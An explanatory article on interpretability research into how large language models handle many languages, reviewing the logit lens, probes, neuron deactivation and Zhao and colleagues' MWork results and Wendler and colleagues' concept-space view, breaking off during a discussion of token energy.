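# Staged accounts of how large language models process many languages

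## The question and the tools used to study it

Large language models are neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of them learn mainly from English text, but they answer questions in many other languages, including some that barely occur in their training data. The staged account is a proposed explanation in which early layers of the network interpret the input, middle layers solve the task in English or in some form common to all languages, and late layers produce the words of the output language. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a version in which the middle layers reason in English.

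A language model that has read mostly English can solve a school arithmetic problem in Swahili: *Roger ana mipira 5 ya tenisi. Ananunua makopo 2 zaidi ya mipira ya tenisi. Kila kopo lina mipira 3. Sasa ana mipira mingapi?* (Roger has 5 tennis balls. He buys 2 more cans of tennis balls. Each can holds 3 balls. How many balls does he have now?) The model can reply "5 + 6 = 11. Jibu ni 11", where "jibu ni" means "the answer is". The input and output are both in Swahili, and the network adds five and six somewhere in between. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) lists three candidates for the internal space in which a model does such work: one centred on English (or whichever language dominates the training data), one that belongs to no language, and one that depends on the input language. If the language does change along the way, two further questions are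 at which layers it changes, and whether the change is clean enough to call the layers on either side separate stages.

Researchers were translating text into English for language models long before anyone looked for a similar detour inside a network. *Is Translation All You Need?* (2024) cites work from 2018 onwards that translated training or test data into English for English-centred models, and later work that told the model to translate or reason in English first. The gains could be large. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), the source of the tennis-ball problem, tested PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters whose training tokens were 78% English and 0.005% Swahili. PaLM solved 35.2% of the Swahili problems when it wrote its steps in Swahili, 44.4% when it wrote them in English, and 51.2% when Google Translate had first put the question into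 English. Thai was an exception, with 52.8% solved using Thai steps and 50.8% after translation. Scores like these made an internal detour through English plausible, but they did not measure what happens inside the network. The first studies to look inside examined mBERT, a multilingual model from 2018 that encodes text but does not continue it. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) summarises several of these studies as evidence that early layers are language-specific and later ones share a language-agnostic space. The studies left open what happens in a model that has to produce text in a language such as Swahili.

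### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. For the token at position $i$ and layer $j$, Wendler and colleagues write this as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

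The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. The update $f_j$ comes from two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at the last word of the problem can reflect that Roger started with five balls. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Its hidden units are usually called "neurons", though the term sometimes also covers parts of the attention matrices.

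After the last layer, $m$, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, $z_i = U h_i^{(m)}$, contains a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

Two consequences of this design come up repeatedly in the multilingual work. First, nobody assigns roles to the layers. They all have the same form and are trained together to predict the next token, so any stages that exist emerged during training. Second, layers add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Traces of Swahili, for example, can persist through layers that don't use them.

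Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively. To compare layers across models, researchers use relative depth, the layer's index divided by the number of layers, so layer 16 of the smallest model and layer 40 of the largest are both at 0.5. English makes up 89.7% of the training data. Chinese makes up only 0.13%, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens, so a model trained mostly on English can still have seen a lot of text in other languages.

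### Reading the middle layers

The simplest way to look at a middle layer is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to that layer's output. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried it on OpenAI's GPT-2 and found that the middle layers often yielded sensible guesses at the next word, which later layers refined. In principle, each layer could have rotated the vectors into a new coordinate system, and the unembedding matrix would then have produced nonsense everywhere but at the end. Nostalgebraist's explanation is that layers add to the residual stream, which tends to keep one coordinate system throughout, and that training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

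Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set the method beside the computation it replaces. From the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, the real output logits are

$$\text{LayerNorm}\left[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\right] W_U$$

where LayerNorm is a rescaling step, each $F_{\ell'}$ is an update still to come, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The lens sets all those updates to zero:

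$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

The lens shows which token the model would output if every remaining layer added nothing to the vector. Suppose the lens ranks "answer" first halfway through a model that goes on to output the Swahili word "jibu". This means the output matrix scores the English word above the Swahili one for the vector at that depth. It doesn't show whether any later layer uses the English word, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability methods, classes the lens as correlational.

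The lens can also miss information that the model holds. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the words "when people say plasma" occur twice. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but under the lens the word ranked low until the last layers. The network must have kept some record of the word earlier to be able to copy it. The lens misses such information partly because a component of the vector at right angles to all the token vectors adds nothing to the logits, as Wendler and colleagues point out, yet later layers can still use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) adds that computation held in attention patterns is also invisible to the lens. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

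The lens is less reliable on some models than on others. Belrose and colleagues found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top guess was often the input token in more than half the layers. This matters for BLOOM, which is multilingual, because a layer will look French if the lens merely returns a French input word. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some vocabulary items over others. The gap between the lens's average token distribution and the model's final one was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the corresponding gap between the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family was 0.0068 bits.

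Their repair, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a learned map, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, trained so that the decoded result matches the model's final prediction. This removes most of the bias, but it makes the lens unsuitable for the multilingual question. A map trained to reproduce a final Chinese prediction will learn to convert any English in the middle layers into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues were looking for that English, so they chose not to use the tuned lens. A more recent variant, the Jacobian lens, uses derivatives averaged over many prompts to estimate how a middle-layer vector will affect the final one, and decodes that estimate. Barez and colleagues regard the result as closer to what the model is computing than to what it will output next. The Jacobian lens still reads one token at a time, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was most informative only between about 38%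 and 92% of the depth.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property such as the language of the prompt from the vectors at one layer. It does not use the output matrix. High accuracy shows that the layer contains enough information to tell Swahili from English, but not that the model uses this information, which may be left over from the input. This limits what probes can settle about the staged account. A middle layer could do arithmetic in a completely language-neutral way while also carrying the information that the reply should be in Swahili, and a language probe would still succeed. Low accuracy is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form the classifier cannot extract.

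There are partial remedies. One is to train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Another, amnesic probing, deletes the probe's direction $w$ from the vector,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and measures what the model can no longer do. If performance falls, the deleted information probably mattered, provided the deletion took nothing else with it. If performance holds up, Barez and colleagues caution, the model may have had a second copy.

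Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for properties nobody has labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, $h \approx b + \sum_k a_k d_k$ with most of the $a_k$ equal to zero. The directions are called features, and researchers name them by looking at the texts on which they are active. If one feature is active on "ball", "mpira" and the French "balle", the three vectors share a direction, as one would expect if the model had a shared concept space. However, the dictionary depends on the autoencoder's training as well as on the model. The known failures that Barez and colleagues list include duplicated features, features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that change with the random seed. In discussing comparisons between models, they also warn that a model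 may not use a feature that researchers find in it, and may contain one that they fail to find.

### Changing the middle layers

The remaining methods intervene. They replace some internal values $S$ during a run and measure the effect on a score $M$, such as accuracy or the logit of the right answer:

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, and $\tilde{h}_S$ stands for the replacement values.

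Deactivation sets a neuron's output to zero. Zhao and colleagues use it as the main test of their proposal, switching off neurons that are important for one language in different parts of the network. If Swahili scores then fall while English scores hold steady, those neurons are necessary for some part of handling Swahili prompts. The test doesn't show which part, because a model will score worse on Swahili arithmetic whether it has lost the ability to parse the question or to write the reply. Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary choice. A network can come to rely on a neuron's average output, and removing that average may do harm unrelated to the neuron's function, so some researchers substitute the mean. At minimum, the test needs a control that switches off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Even with that control, finding no effect is only weak evidence that the neurons are uninvolved,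 because transformers often carry the same information by more than one route.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. For example, one might run the model on a prompt asking for the Swahili word for "ball" and on another asking for the French word for "book", copy the residual stream at the last token from one run into the other at some layer, and see whether the output changes its language, its content or both. A change shows that the copied vector is sufficient, in that setting, to alter that aspect of the output, but not where the model computed it. The residual stream at layer 40 contains the sum of everything that layers 1 to 40 have written, so a patch there can succeed even if the relevant computation finished at layer 12. Patching between languages is also harder because the same sentence breaks into different numbers of tokens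 in Swahili and in English, so it is often unclear which positions in the two runs correspond. Schut and colleagues had to use heuristics to match positions when they applied a related technique, causal tracing, to find where models hold facts about capital cities.

A steering vector is a direction added to the stream while the model runs. The usual recipe subtracts average activations on one kind of text from those on another,

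$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{wanted}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{unwanted}], \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Subtract English sentences from their Swahili translations, add the result in a middle layer, and the model may switch to Swahili. If it does so reliably, that direction has a causal influence on the output language. It does not follow that the model ordinarily chooses its language by moving along that direction. A large enough push can take the vectors outside the range the network met in training, and it can act on several features at once or get its result by a route the network does not otherwise use. Schut and colleagues checked their steered outputs for stuttering, a common symptom of pushing too hard, and still list the problem among their limitations.

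### The test sets

The Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark (MGSM) consists of 250 English word problems that professional translators translated into ten other languages, including Swahili. With 250 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between languages deserve little weight. The answers are Arabic numerals in every language, which makes scoring easy but lets a model get full marks without producing a word of Swahili. The final score therefore barely tests the stage that is supposed to produce the output language.

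XQuAD pairs paragraphs with questions whose answers are spans of the paragraph. X-CSQA contains multiple-choice questions about common sense. XLSum consists of BBC news articles with short summaries, and because the model has to write the summary itself, the task does test text generation. Belebele contains multiple-choice questions about short passages, the same ones in every language. FLORES+ is a collection of sentences translated into many languages, used to test translation and to compare the internal vectors of sentences that mean the same thing.

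### What "separable" could mean

Researchers who speak of stages can mean at least four different things, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from this.

One claim is that the stages occupy distinct layers. If so, it should be possible to divide the network by depth into early layers that interpret the input, middle layers that solve the task and late layers that produce the output, with little overlap. The claim fails if the network is still working out the answer in layers where it is already choosing Swahili words for the output.

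Another claim is that the stages run in a fixed order, so that the model determines the content of its output before the language, whatever the prompt. The order can hold even where the boundaries between stages are blurred. It can also vary between tasks or languages, which a curve averaged over many prompts would hide.

A stronger requirement is selective damage, meaning that disabling one stage should leave the others working. With only the output stage disabled, the model should still work out that Roger has eleven balls, and perhaps report it in English. With only the input stage disabled, it should fail on the Swahili question but still write good Swahili when the question is in English. Deactivation is the natural test, as long as the experimenter measures which abilities remain as well as which are lost.

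The last is replaceability, which means that the layers of one stage can come from another model and the whole still works. Layer swapping tests this by building one model from the layers of two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. Stages that are separable in the full sense occupy distinct layers, run in a fixed order, and can be damaged or replaced one at a time. Replaceability alone, however, is weaker evidence than it looks. Belrose and colleagues cite experiments that joined the bottom layers of one network to the top layers of another, independently trained one. Only a linear map and an offset connected the two parts, yet little performance was lost. If networks tolerate this, a successful swap does not necessarily mean that the cut fell on a boundary between stages.

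## The view that models translate into English, solve, and translate back

The most literal staged account is the Multilingual Workflow, or MWork, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024. On this account, the early layers turn a non-English prompt into English, and the last few turn the result back into the language of the prompt. In between, the attention blocks reason in English and the feed-forward blocks supply knowledge, including some learned from other languages. Given a Swahili word problem about Roger's tennis balls, the model would do the addition in English in its middle layers, and Swahili would matter mainly in the first and last layers.

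This view is plausible because a network that has learned arithmetic mostly from English text could save capacity by using the same components for Swahili problems. It would also explain why PaLM solved more Swahili problems when it wrote its steps in English. The separate roles proposed for attention and feed-forward blocks in the middle layers come from earlier work on English, which linked attention blocks to multi-step reasoning and described feed-forward blocks as a memory for facts.

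However, Zhao and colleagues describe what the early layers produce sometimes as English and sometimes as "a unified representation" of diverse linguistic features. A representation could be common to all languages without being English, and most of their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

### English tokens in the middle layers

The proposal began with a count of English and non-English tokens at each layer. Zhao and colleagues gave non-English prompts to Vicuna-13b-v1.5, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2, and to BLOOMZ-7b1, whose developers claim it supports 46 languages. They decoded the vectors after every layer into vocabulary tokens, as the logit lens does, and used Google's language detector, cld3, to sort the tokens into English and non-English. They counted tokens that cld3 could not classify reliably as non-words. The early layers yielded mostly non-English tokens,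 the middle layers mostly English ones, and the final layers mostly non-English ones again. The three stages of MWork follow this pattern.

A single token gives a language detector little evidence. "Table", for instance, is a word in both English and French. The team's published code, DAMO-NLP-SG's *multilingual_analysis*, also decodes the 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position, most of which the model would never output. If the count weights them all equally, it mainly reflects these unlikely tokens, which may look English because so much of the vocabulary is English. These problems make the height of the English hump hard to interpret. They don't explain why it rises and falls, since the detector and the vocabulary are the same at every depth. Something does change in the middle layers, but the count, like any reading of the lens, is only correlational evidence.

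### Finding the neurons that a language needs

To get causal evidence, Zhao and colleagues tried to impair a model's ability to process one language at a time. They chose which neurons to target with Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), which needs only text in that language, without labels or translations. PLND treats each row or column of a parameter matrix as a neuron, so it covers the attention blocks as well as the feed-forward blocks.

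Take a neuron $N$ in layer $i$, and let $h_i$ be the vectors that enter the layer when the model reads a document $c$. Write $T_i$ for the layer's normal computation and $T_i \backslash N$ for the same computation with the neuron's parameters set to zero. The neuron's importance for the document is the distance between the two outputs:

$$\text{Imp}(N \mid c) = \left\| T_i \backslash N(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \right\|_2$$

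A neuron counts as specific to French if its importance reaches a threshold $\epsilon$ on every document in a French collection $C$:

$$\{N : \text{Imp}(N \mid c) \geq \epsilon \ \text{ for all } c \in C\}$$

The collections came from web text and ranged from 20,000 documents for Chinese, Spanish and Russian to 180,000 for English.

Zeroing the neurons one at a time would take far too long, so PLND computes a whole block at once. In the feed-forward block of a Llama-type model, the input $x$ first becomes a vector of hidden activations, $h_{\text{ffn}} = \text{SiLU}(W_{gate}(x)) \cdot W_{up}(x)$, where SiLU is a smooth activation function and the product is taken entry by entry. A last matrix, $W_{down}$, maps this vector back to the residual stream. Switching off neuron $k$ removes only the $k$-th entry of $h_{\text{ffn}}$, so

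$$\text{Imp}(k \mid c) = \left\| (h_{\text{ffn}} \cdot \text{Mask}[k])\, W_{down} \right\|_2$$

where $\text{Mask}[k]$ has a one in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Putting all the masks into one diagonal matrix yields the importance of every neuron in parallel. For a single token, the formula reduces to the size of the activation, $|h_{\text{ffn}}[k]|$, times the length of the $k$-th row of $W_{down}$. A neuron therefore scores high if it is strongly active and what it writes to the stream is large.

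The same shortcut works for the value matrix of an attention block. The query and key matrices sit inside a softmax and need an approximation. Let $Q$ and $K$ be the queries and keys for the document. Removing column $k$ of the query matrix changes the table of attention scores by $\Delta_k = Q_{:,k} K_{:,k}^\top$, and PLND takes the resulting change in the attention weights as a stand-in for the change in the output:

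$$\text{Imp}(k \mid c) \approx \left\| \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top - \Delta_k}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \right\|_2$$

This formula would count a query neuron as important even if it only shifted attention between two positions carrying the same information, which would leave the block's output unchanged. The paper also describes a threshold for selecting neurons, but the published code's settings specify the top 1,000 attention neurons and top 2,000 feed-forward neurons in each layer. A ranking produces candidates in every layer, including layers where no neuron matters much.

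Deactivating a small share of neurons still had a large effect on summarisation. On the XLSum task, Zhao and colleagues switched off the neurons for the article's language, about 0.13% of all neurons. Averaged across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, Vicuna-7b's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral-7b's fell from 25.8 to 0.21. When they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons, the averages were 26.7 and 25.7.

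So a very small set of neurons is indispensable for summarising in French. The set may not be specific to French, because the definition doesn't compare languages. A neuron that is important for every text in every language would also meet the definition for French. English scores from the XLSum experiment might have revealed such neurons, but none are reported. Later selection methods allow neurons to be shared between languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses one such method, which classed 93.3% of Chinese-associated neurons in Llama-3.1-8B as belonging to several languages.

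Zhao and colleagues also used PLND to argue for splitting the middle stage in two. In Mistral, they found fewer language-specific neurons in the attention blocks of the middle layers than in those of other layers, while the number in the feed-forward blocks stayed level across all layers. They inferred that the middle layers use attention to reason in English and feed-forward blocks to draw on knowledge in many languages. However, the attention blocks would show the same dip if they worked in a language-neutral way rather than in English.

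### Deactivating one stage at a time

The main tests used Vicuna-7b-v1.5 and Mistral-7b-Instruct-v0.2, which have 32 layers each. Zhao and colleagues did not use Meta's chat version of Llama 2 because it answered in English whatever the language of the question. Vicuna starts from the same base model, so the choice of output language must depend a good deal on fine-tuning. The tests covered English, German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, each of which makes up more than 0.1% of Llama 2's training data, although not every test set has all six. They did not cover languages such as Swahili and Thai, in which the models perform much worse.

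Zhao and colleagues tested each proposed function on its own dataset: XQuAD for understanding, MGSM for reasoning, X-CSQA for knowledge and XLSum for generation. They looked for neuron deactivations that lower scores in the affected language with little effect on English. Their summary measure is the change in English minus the change in the other languages, so a high value means that deactivation mainly harmed the other languages. The English scores are averages over several runs, one for each language whose neurons they switched off.

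| Test | Language-specific neurons switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other | Mistral, English | Mistral, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD | none | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| | understanding layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| | solving layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| | generation layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| MGSM | none | 20.4 | 13.1 | 46.0 | 26.3 |
| | solving layers | 7.2 | 3.4 | 38.2 | 18.4 |
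| | understanding and generation layers | 18.1 | 8.3 | 44.0 | 18.1 |
| | all except attention in the solving layers | 19.0 | 7.8 | 46.2 | 18.3 |
| X-CSQA | none | 57.8 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 37.5 |
| | attention in the solving layers | 33.7 | 30.3 | 51.2 | 28.9 |
| | feed-forward in the solving layers | 57.5 | 37.5 | 61.2 | 35.1 |
| XLSum | none | 13.1 | 26.6 | 13.5 | 25.8 |
| | generation layers | 13.1 | 25.7 | 13.8 | 24.3 |

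Some of the differences printed in the paper do not match the scores beside them. In one row, Vicuna's English XQuAD score falls from 57.5 to 40.9, a loss of 16.6 points, but the paper gives the loss as 15.9.

The evidence for MWork is strongest for the understanding stage. Switching off a language's neurons in the early layers lowered scores in the non-English languages by 7.9 points in Vicuna and 7.3 in Mistral, compared with about one point in English. Switching off random neurons or those in the generation layers had little effect. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the early layers are responsible for understanding non-English input.

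However, they had set the boundaries of those layers by looking for this same pattern. They tried several settings on the Chinese part of XQuAD and chose the number of layers for each stage that reduced the Chinese score most and the English score least. The understanding test uses XQuAD again, and its Chinese row repeats the scores from the tuning run. German and Spanish are a fairer test because they played no part in the tuning, and the effect there is somewhat smaller but still present. Their scores fell by about 6.4 points on average in both models, while the English score fell by 1.6 in Vicuna and 1.2 in Mistral.

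The tuning runs provide evidence about where the understanding stage ends. In Vicuna, the Chinese loss was 1.6 points with four understanding layers, 0.4 with six and 10.6 with eight. In Mistral, it was 2.5, 9.4 and 11.7. Zhao and colleagues settled on eight understanding layers and two generation layers for Vicuna, and six and three for Mistral. Vicuna's jump between six and eight layers could mean that the conversion of Chinese input finishes at about a quarter of the depth. It could also mean that the network compensates for missing neurons up to some point and then fails. They report no results beyond eight layers. If the loss kept growing with ten or twelve, eight would mark where the search ended rather than where a stage ends.

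The deactivations are much less selective between languages in the solving layers. Vicuna lost 13.2 points in English and 9.7 in the other languages on MGSM, and 16.6 and 15.3 on XQuAD. Zhao and colleagues interpret the drop in all languages as a sign that the model relies on English in these layers. In the slides for their conference talk, *How do LLMs handle multilingualism?*, they note that English is "also destroyed".

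A simpler explanation is that PLND selected neurons that many languages need. The results for single languages support this. Switching off the "Spanish" neurons in Vicuna's solving layers cut the English XQuAD score from 57.5 to 29.5. On X-CSQA, switching off the "German" neurons in the attention blocks of those layers cut the English score from 57.8 to 34.8, but the German score only from 43.8 to 43.4. PLND selected these neurons for their importance to German text, but it is very hard to call them German-specific when they mattered so much more for English on that task. A model that worked in a shared concept space could show an equally broad drop in scores when such neurons were switched off, without using English as such.

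A more direct test would be to switch off middle-layer neurons that matter for English but not for German. If the model solves German problems in English, its German scores should then fall too. The paper's tables don't include this test.

Comparing losses in points makes the simpler explanation look slightly stronger than it is, because Vicuna solved only 13.1% of the non-English problems to begin with. Vicuna lost 74% of its non-English score on MGSM and 65% of its English score, while Mistral lost 30% and 17%. Switching off random neurons in Mistral's solving layers lowered its English score by 6.8 points, nearly as much as the 7.8 points lost when language-specific neurons were switched off. In the other languages, the losses were 2.3 points with random neurons and 7.9 with language-specific ones. Damage to Mistral's middle layers thus seems to hurt English more or less regardless of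 which neurons are switched off, but to hurt the other languages more when those neurons are language-specific.

The evidence that attention does the reasoning comes from the run that spared only the language-specific attention neurons in the solving layers. Both models kept most of their English ability in that run. The measure of selective damage was higher than when Zhao and colleagues switched off the understanding and generation layers alone, rising from 2.6 to 4.0 in Vicuna and from 6.2 to 8.2 in Mistral. Most of that rise came from the English scores, which were 0.9 and 2.2 points higher, or about two and six problems out of 250, while the non-English scores barely changed. Zhao and colleagues did not run an MGSM test that switched off only the language-specific attention neurons in the solving layers.

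On X-CSQA, which tests knowledge, switching off the attention neurons in the solving layers lowered the English score by 24.1 points in Vicuna and 10.5 in Mistral, and scores in the other languages by about nine points in both models. Switching off the feed-forward neurons in the same layers lowered scores in the other languages by 2.0 points in Vicuna and 2.4 in Mistral, and the English score by half a point or less. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward blocks hold the multilingual knowledge a model needs for non-English questions, while attention is necessary in every language.

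The loss is selective but small, and it may not be a loss of knowledge. Common-sense questions seldom depend on facts found only in French texts. If the model had already converted the question into English, it is unclear why it would need a French store of facts to answer it. The feed-forward neurons might instead be helping to interpret French words in layers where, according to MWork, interpretation should be over. We can't tell from a multiple-choice score whether the model lacked a fact or misread a word.

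Switching off the generation layers lowered scores in the non-English languages by about one ROUGE-L point in Vicuna (the paper reports 1.1) and 1.5 in Mistral, but did not lower them in English. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that the last layers produce the output language. They add that the ability to produce a language disappears completely only when all of its neurons are switched off.

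That addition points to a problem, because Vicuna's average was 0.37 with all the French, Chinese, Spanish or Russian neurons off, but 25.7 with only those in the generation layers off. Almost all of the damage in the first experiment must therefore come from other layers, or from a combination of layers. The number of neurons turned off is unlikely to explain the difference, since Zhao and colleagues say they kept it the same in every setting. With the generation-layer neurons off, Vicuna's French score went from 14.2 to 13.8. It would have dropped far more if the model had begun to summarise French articles in English, so Vicuna evidently went on writing French without the neurons that were supposed to produce it. The conversion could begin well before the last two or three layers. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) later split the final stage into two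 parts, in which the model first moves into an output space and then produces words.

The generation test on XLSum does not include runs with the understanding or solving layers switched off, which would help to locate the damage. Of the four tests, only XQuAD compares all three groups of layers separately. The MGSM test switched off the understanding and generation layers together, so a drop in performance could come from either. To show the selective damage that separable stages require, the team would need to test every group of layers on every task, preferably recording the language the model answered in. In their slides, *How do LLMs handle multilingualism?*, the team wrote that they had "(basically) verified" the framework. This seems fair for the early layers, but the tests provide much less evidence for the other two stages.

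### Training only the selected neurons

If a language depends on a small set of neurons, training only those neurons should improve performance in that language with little training. Zhao and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7b-v0.1, a base model, using ordinary next-token prediction on Wikipedia articles. With 400 documents per language, average scores for German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian rose by 4.4 points on XQuAD and 4.3 on X-CSQA, both question-answering sets, by 3.4 on MGSM and by 2.3 on XLSum. Average scores across the four tasks also rose for languages in which the model was initially weaker: Vietnamese from 32.7 to 34.9, Thai from 25.6 to 28.5, Arabic from 21.7 to 23.4 and Swahili from 15.1 to 16.9. Training an equal number of random neurons on the same amount of text left the scores for these four languages unchanged or slightly lower. Training on 800 documents gave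 worse results than training on 400, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to overfitting to Wikipedia.

This is a useful training recipe, but one result is awkward for the claim that the neurons are language-specific. English improved from 41.1 to 44.6 on average after training on Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili text, with no English text, and this gain was larger than that of any of the four trained languages. Zhao and colleagues see it as a benefit of neurons having distinct responsibilities for different languages. But if the selected neurons were responsible only for Swahili, training them should have left English about the same, as Zhao and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper. The gain makes more sense if many of the neurons serve several languages. The random control shows that PLND finds neurons worth training, but those could be general neurons.

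Zhao and colleagues tested whether shared neurons explain their results, using Mistral on MGSM. The neurons that appear in every language's set make up 0.02% of the network. When they left those neurons on and switched off the rest of the selected ones, the non-English score was 18.7, compared with 18.3 when all the selected neurons were off. When they spared every neuron that a language shares with English, the score was 20.2, still well below the original 26.3. They concluded that the shared neurons do not do general comprehension or reasoning. However, both checks started from the set that already excluded attention neurons in the solving layers. Those neurons are the strongest candidates for that role, because switching them off harmed English the most on X-CSQA.

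### BLOOMZ and Chinese Llama

Vicuna and Mistral are both dominated by English, so Zhao and colleagues also looked at two models with different training. In BLOOMZ, the neuron sets of different languages overlap much less than in Vicuna or Mistral, which they interpret as greater independence between languages. (The main text of the conference version, however, describes BLOOMZ's neurons as following similar patterns to those of the other two.) Yet they had also counted mostly English tokens in BLOOMZ's middle layers. If all languages passed through the same English machinery there, one would expect some of the same neurons to be important for all of them. The low overlap suggests that the English tokens are a poor guide to which parts of the network the languages share.

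Chinese Llama is a Llama model with an extended Chinese vocabulary, further pretraining on Chinese text and Chinese instruction tuning. Chinese tokens dominate its middle layers whatever the language of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found its language-specific neurons "notably absent" and describe it as a Chinese-centric model. The extended vocabulary complicates the comparison, because it increases the number of Chinese tokens that the lens can detect. Even so, the result is evidence against English having any special role in the workflow. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) likewise cites Japanese-adapted models that default to their dominant training language. At most, MWork could be generalised to say that models solve problems in whichever language dominated their training. For Chinese Llama, additional training on top of an English-centred model was enough to change that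 language.

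## The view that the middle layers hold shared concepts that lean towards English

Another version of the staged account keeps MWork's three stages but holds that the middle layers work with concepts shared by all the model's languages. A Swahili question about tennis balls would produce vectors that represent balls, cans and addition, rather than the English words for them. On this view, the logit lens still finds English words in those layers because the concept vectors lie closer to English output words than to those of other languages, not because the model has translated the question into English.

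Wendler and colleagues arrived at this view in 2024 while investigating whether Llama 2 uses English as an internal pivot. They found English in the middle layers, where they would expect it if the model used such a pivot, but concluded that the model's common internal language consists of concepts biased towards English.

### Following one word through Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues wrote prompts with only one sensible next word, so they did not need the language detector that Zhao and colleagues had used. At each layer, they only had to look up two words with the lens, the correct one in the output language and its English equivalent.

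They used three tasks. In the translation task, the model is given four words with their translations and has to translate a fifth, such as the French "fleur" (flower) into the Chinese "花". The repetition task has the same layout, but both words in each pair are in the same language, so the model only has to copy. In the cloze task, the model fills a gap in a sentence, such as one about something people give as a gift and find in gardens.

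For Chinese, the team searched Llama 2's vocabulary for words that are a single token and have a single-token English translation. This gave them 139 words for the repetition and cloze tasks. The probability of Chinese at layer $j$ is then just the probability that the lens assigns to the Chinese token $t_{\text{ZH}}$ at the last position $n$ of the prompt:

$$P(\text{lang} = \text{ZH} \mid h_n^{(j)}) = P(x_{n+1} = t_{\text{ZH}} \mid h_n^{(j)})$$

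The probability of English is defined in the same way, using the token $t_{\text{EN}}$. The two probabilities need not add up to one, since the lens may give a high probability to an unrelated token. The lists had 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these words take several tokens, so the team counted every token that could begin the word. They dropped words that start with the same token as their English translation, such as the French "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph".

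All three sizes of Llama 2 behaved similarly on the translation and cloze tasks. In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly and then rose quickly in the last five layers. In the translation task, the word in the input language had no probability at any layer. When the model translated "fleur" into "花", for example, the lens showed "flower" in intermediate layers but never showed "fleur". Mistral-7B gave similar results.

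On the repetition task, English was less prominent, and Chinese rose at the same time as English or even faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenisation might explain this, since the detour through English may be smaller when the model has a single token for the word. Every Chinese word on their list has its own token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Their Estonian results fit this explanation badly. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian behaved most like Chinese and overtook English in the middle layers. Perhaps copying a word requires little of its meaning, so the model can partly bypass the stage in which English shows up.

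### The geometric argument for concepts

So far, these results would suit an English pivot just as well. Wendler and colleagues preferred another reading because of the direction in which the middle-layer vectors point. If a vector were mainly an English word waiting for translation, it should point towards the region where the model's output words lie. They measured this with a quantity they call token energy. Let $\hat{U}$ be the unembedding matrix with each of its $v$ rows rescaled to length one. Then

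$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,\|\hat{U}h\|_2^2 \,/\, \|h\|_2^2}{\frac{1}{v^2}\,\|\hat{U}\hat{U}^\top\|_F^2}$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between $h$ and the token vectors, and the denominator is the average squared cosine among the token vectors. The fraction is 0 if $h$ is at right angles to every token vector, and 1, or 100%, if $h$ lines up with the token vectors as well as a typical token vector does.

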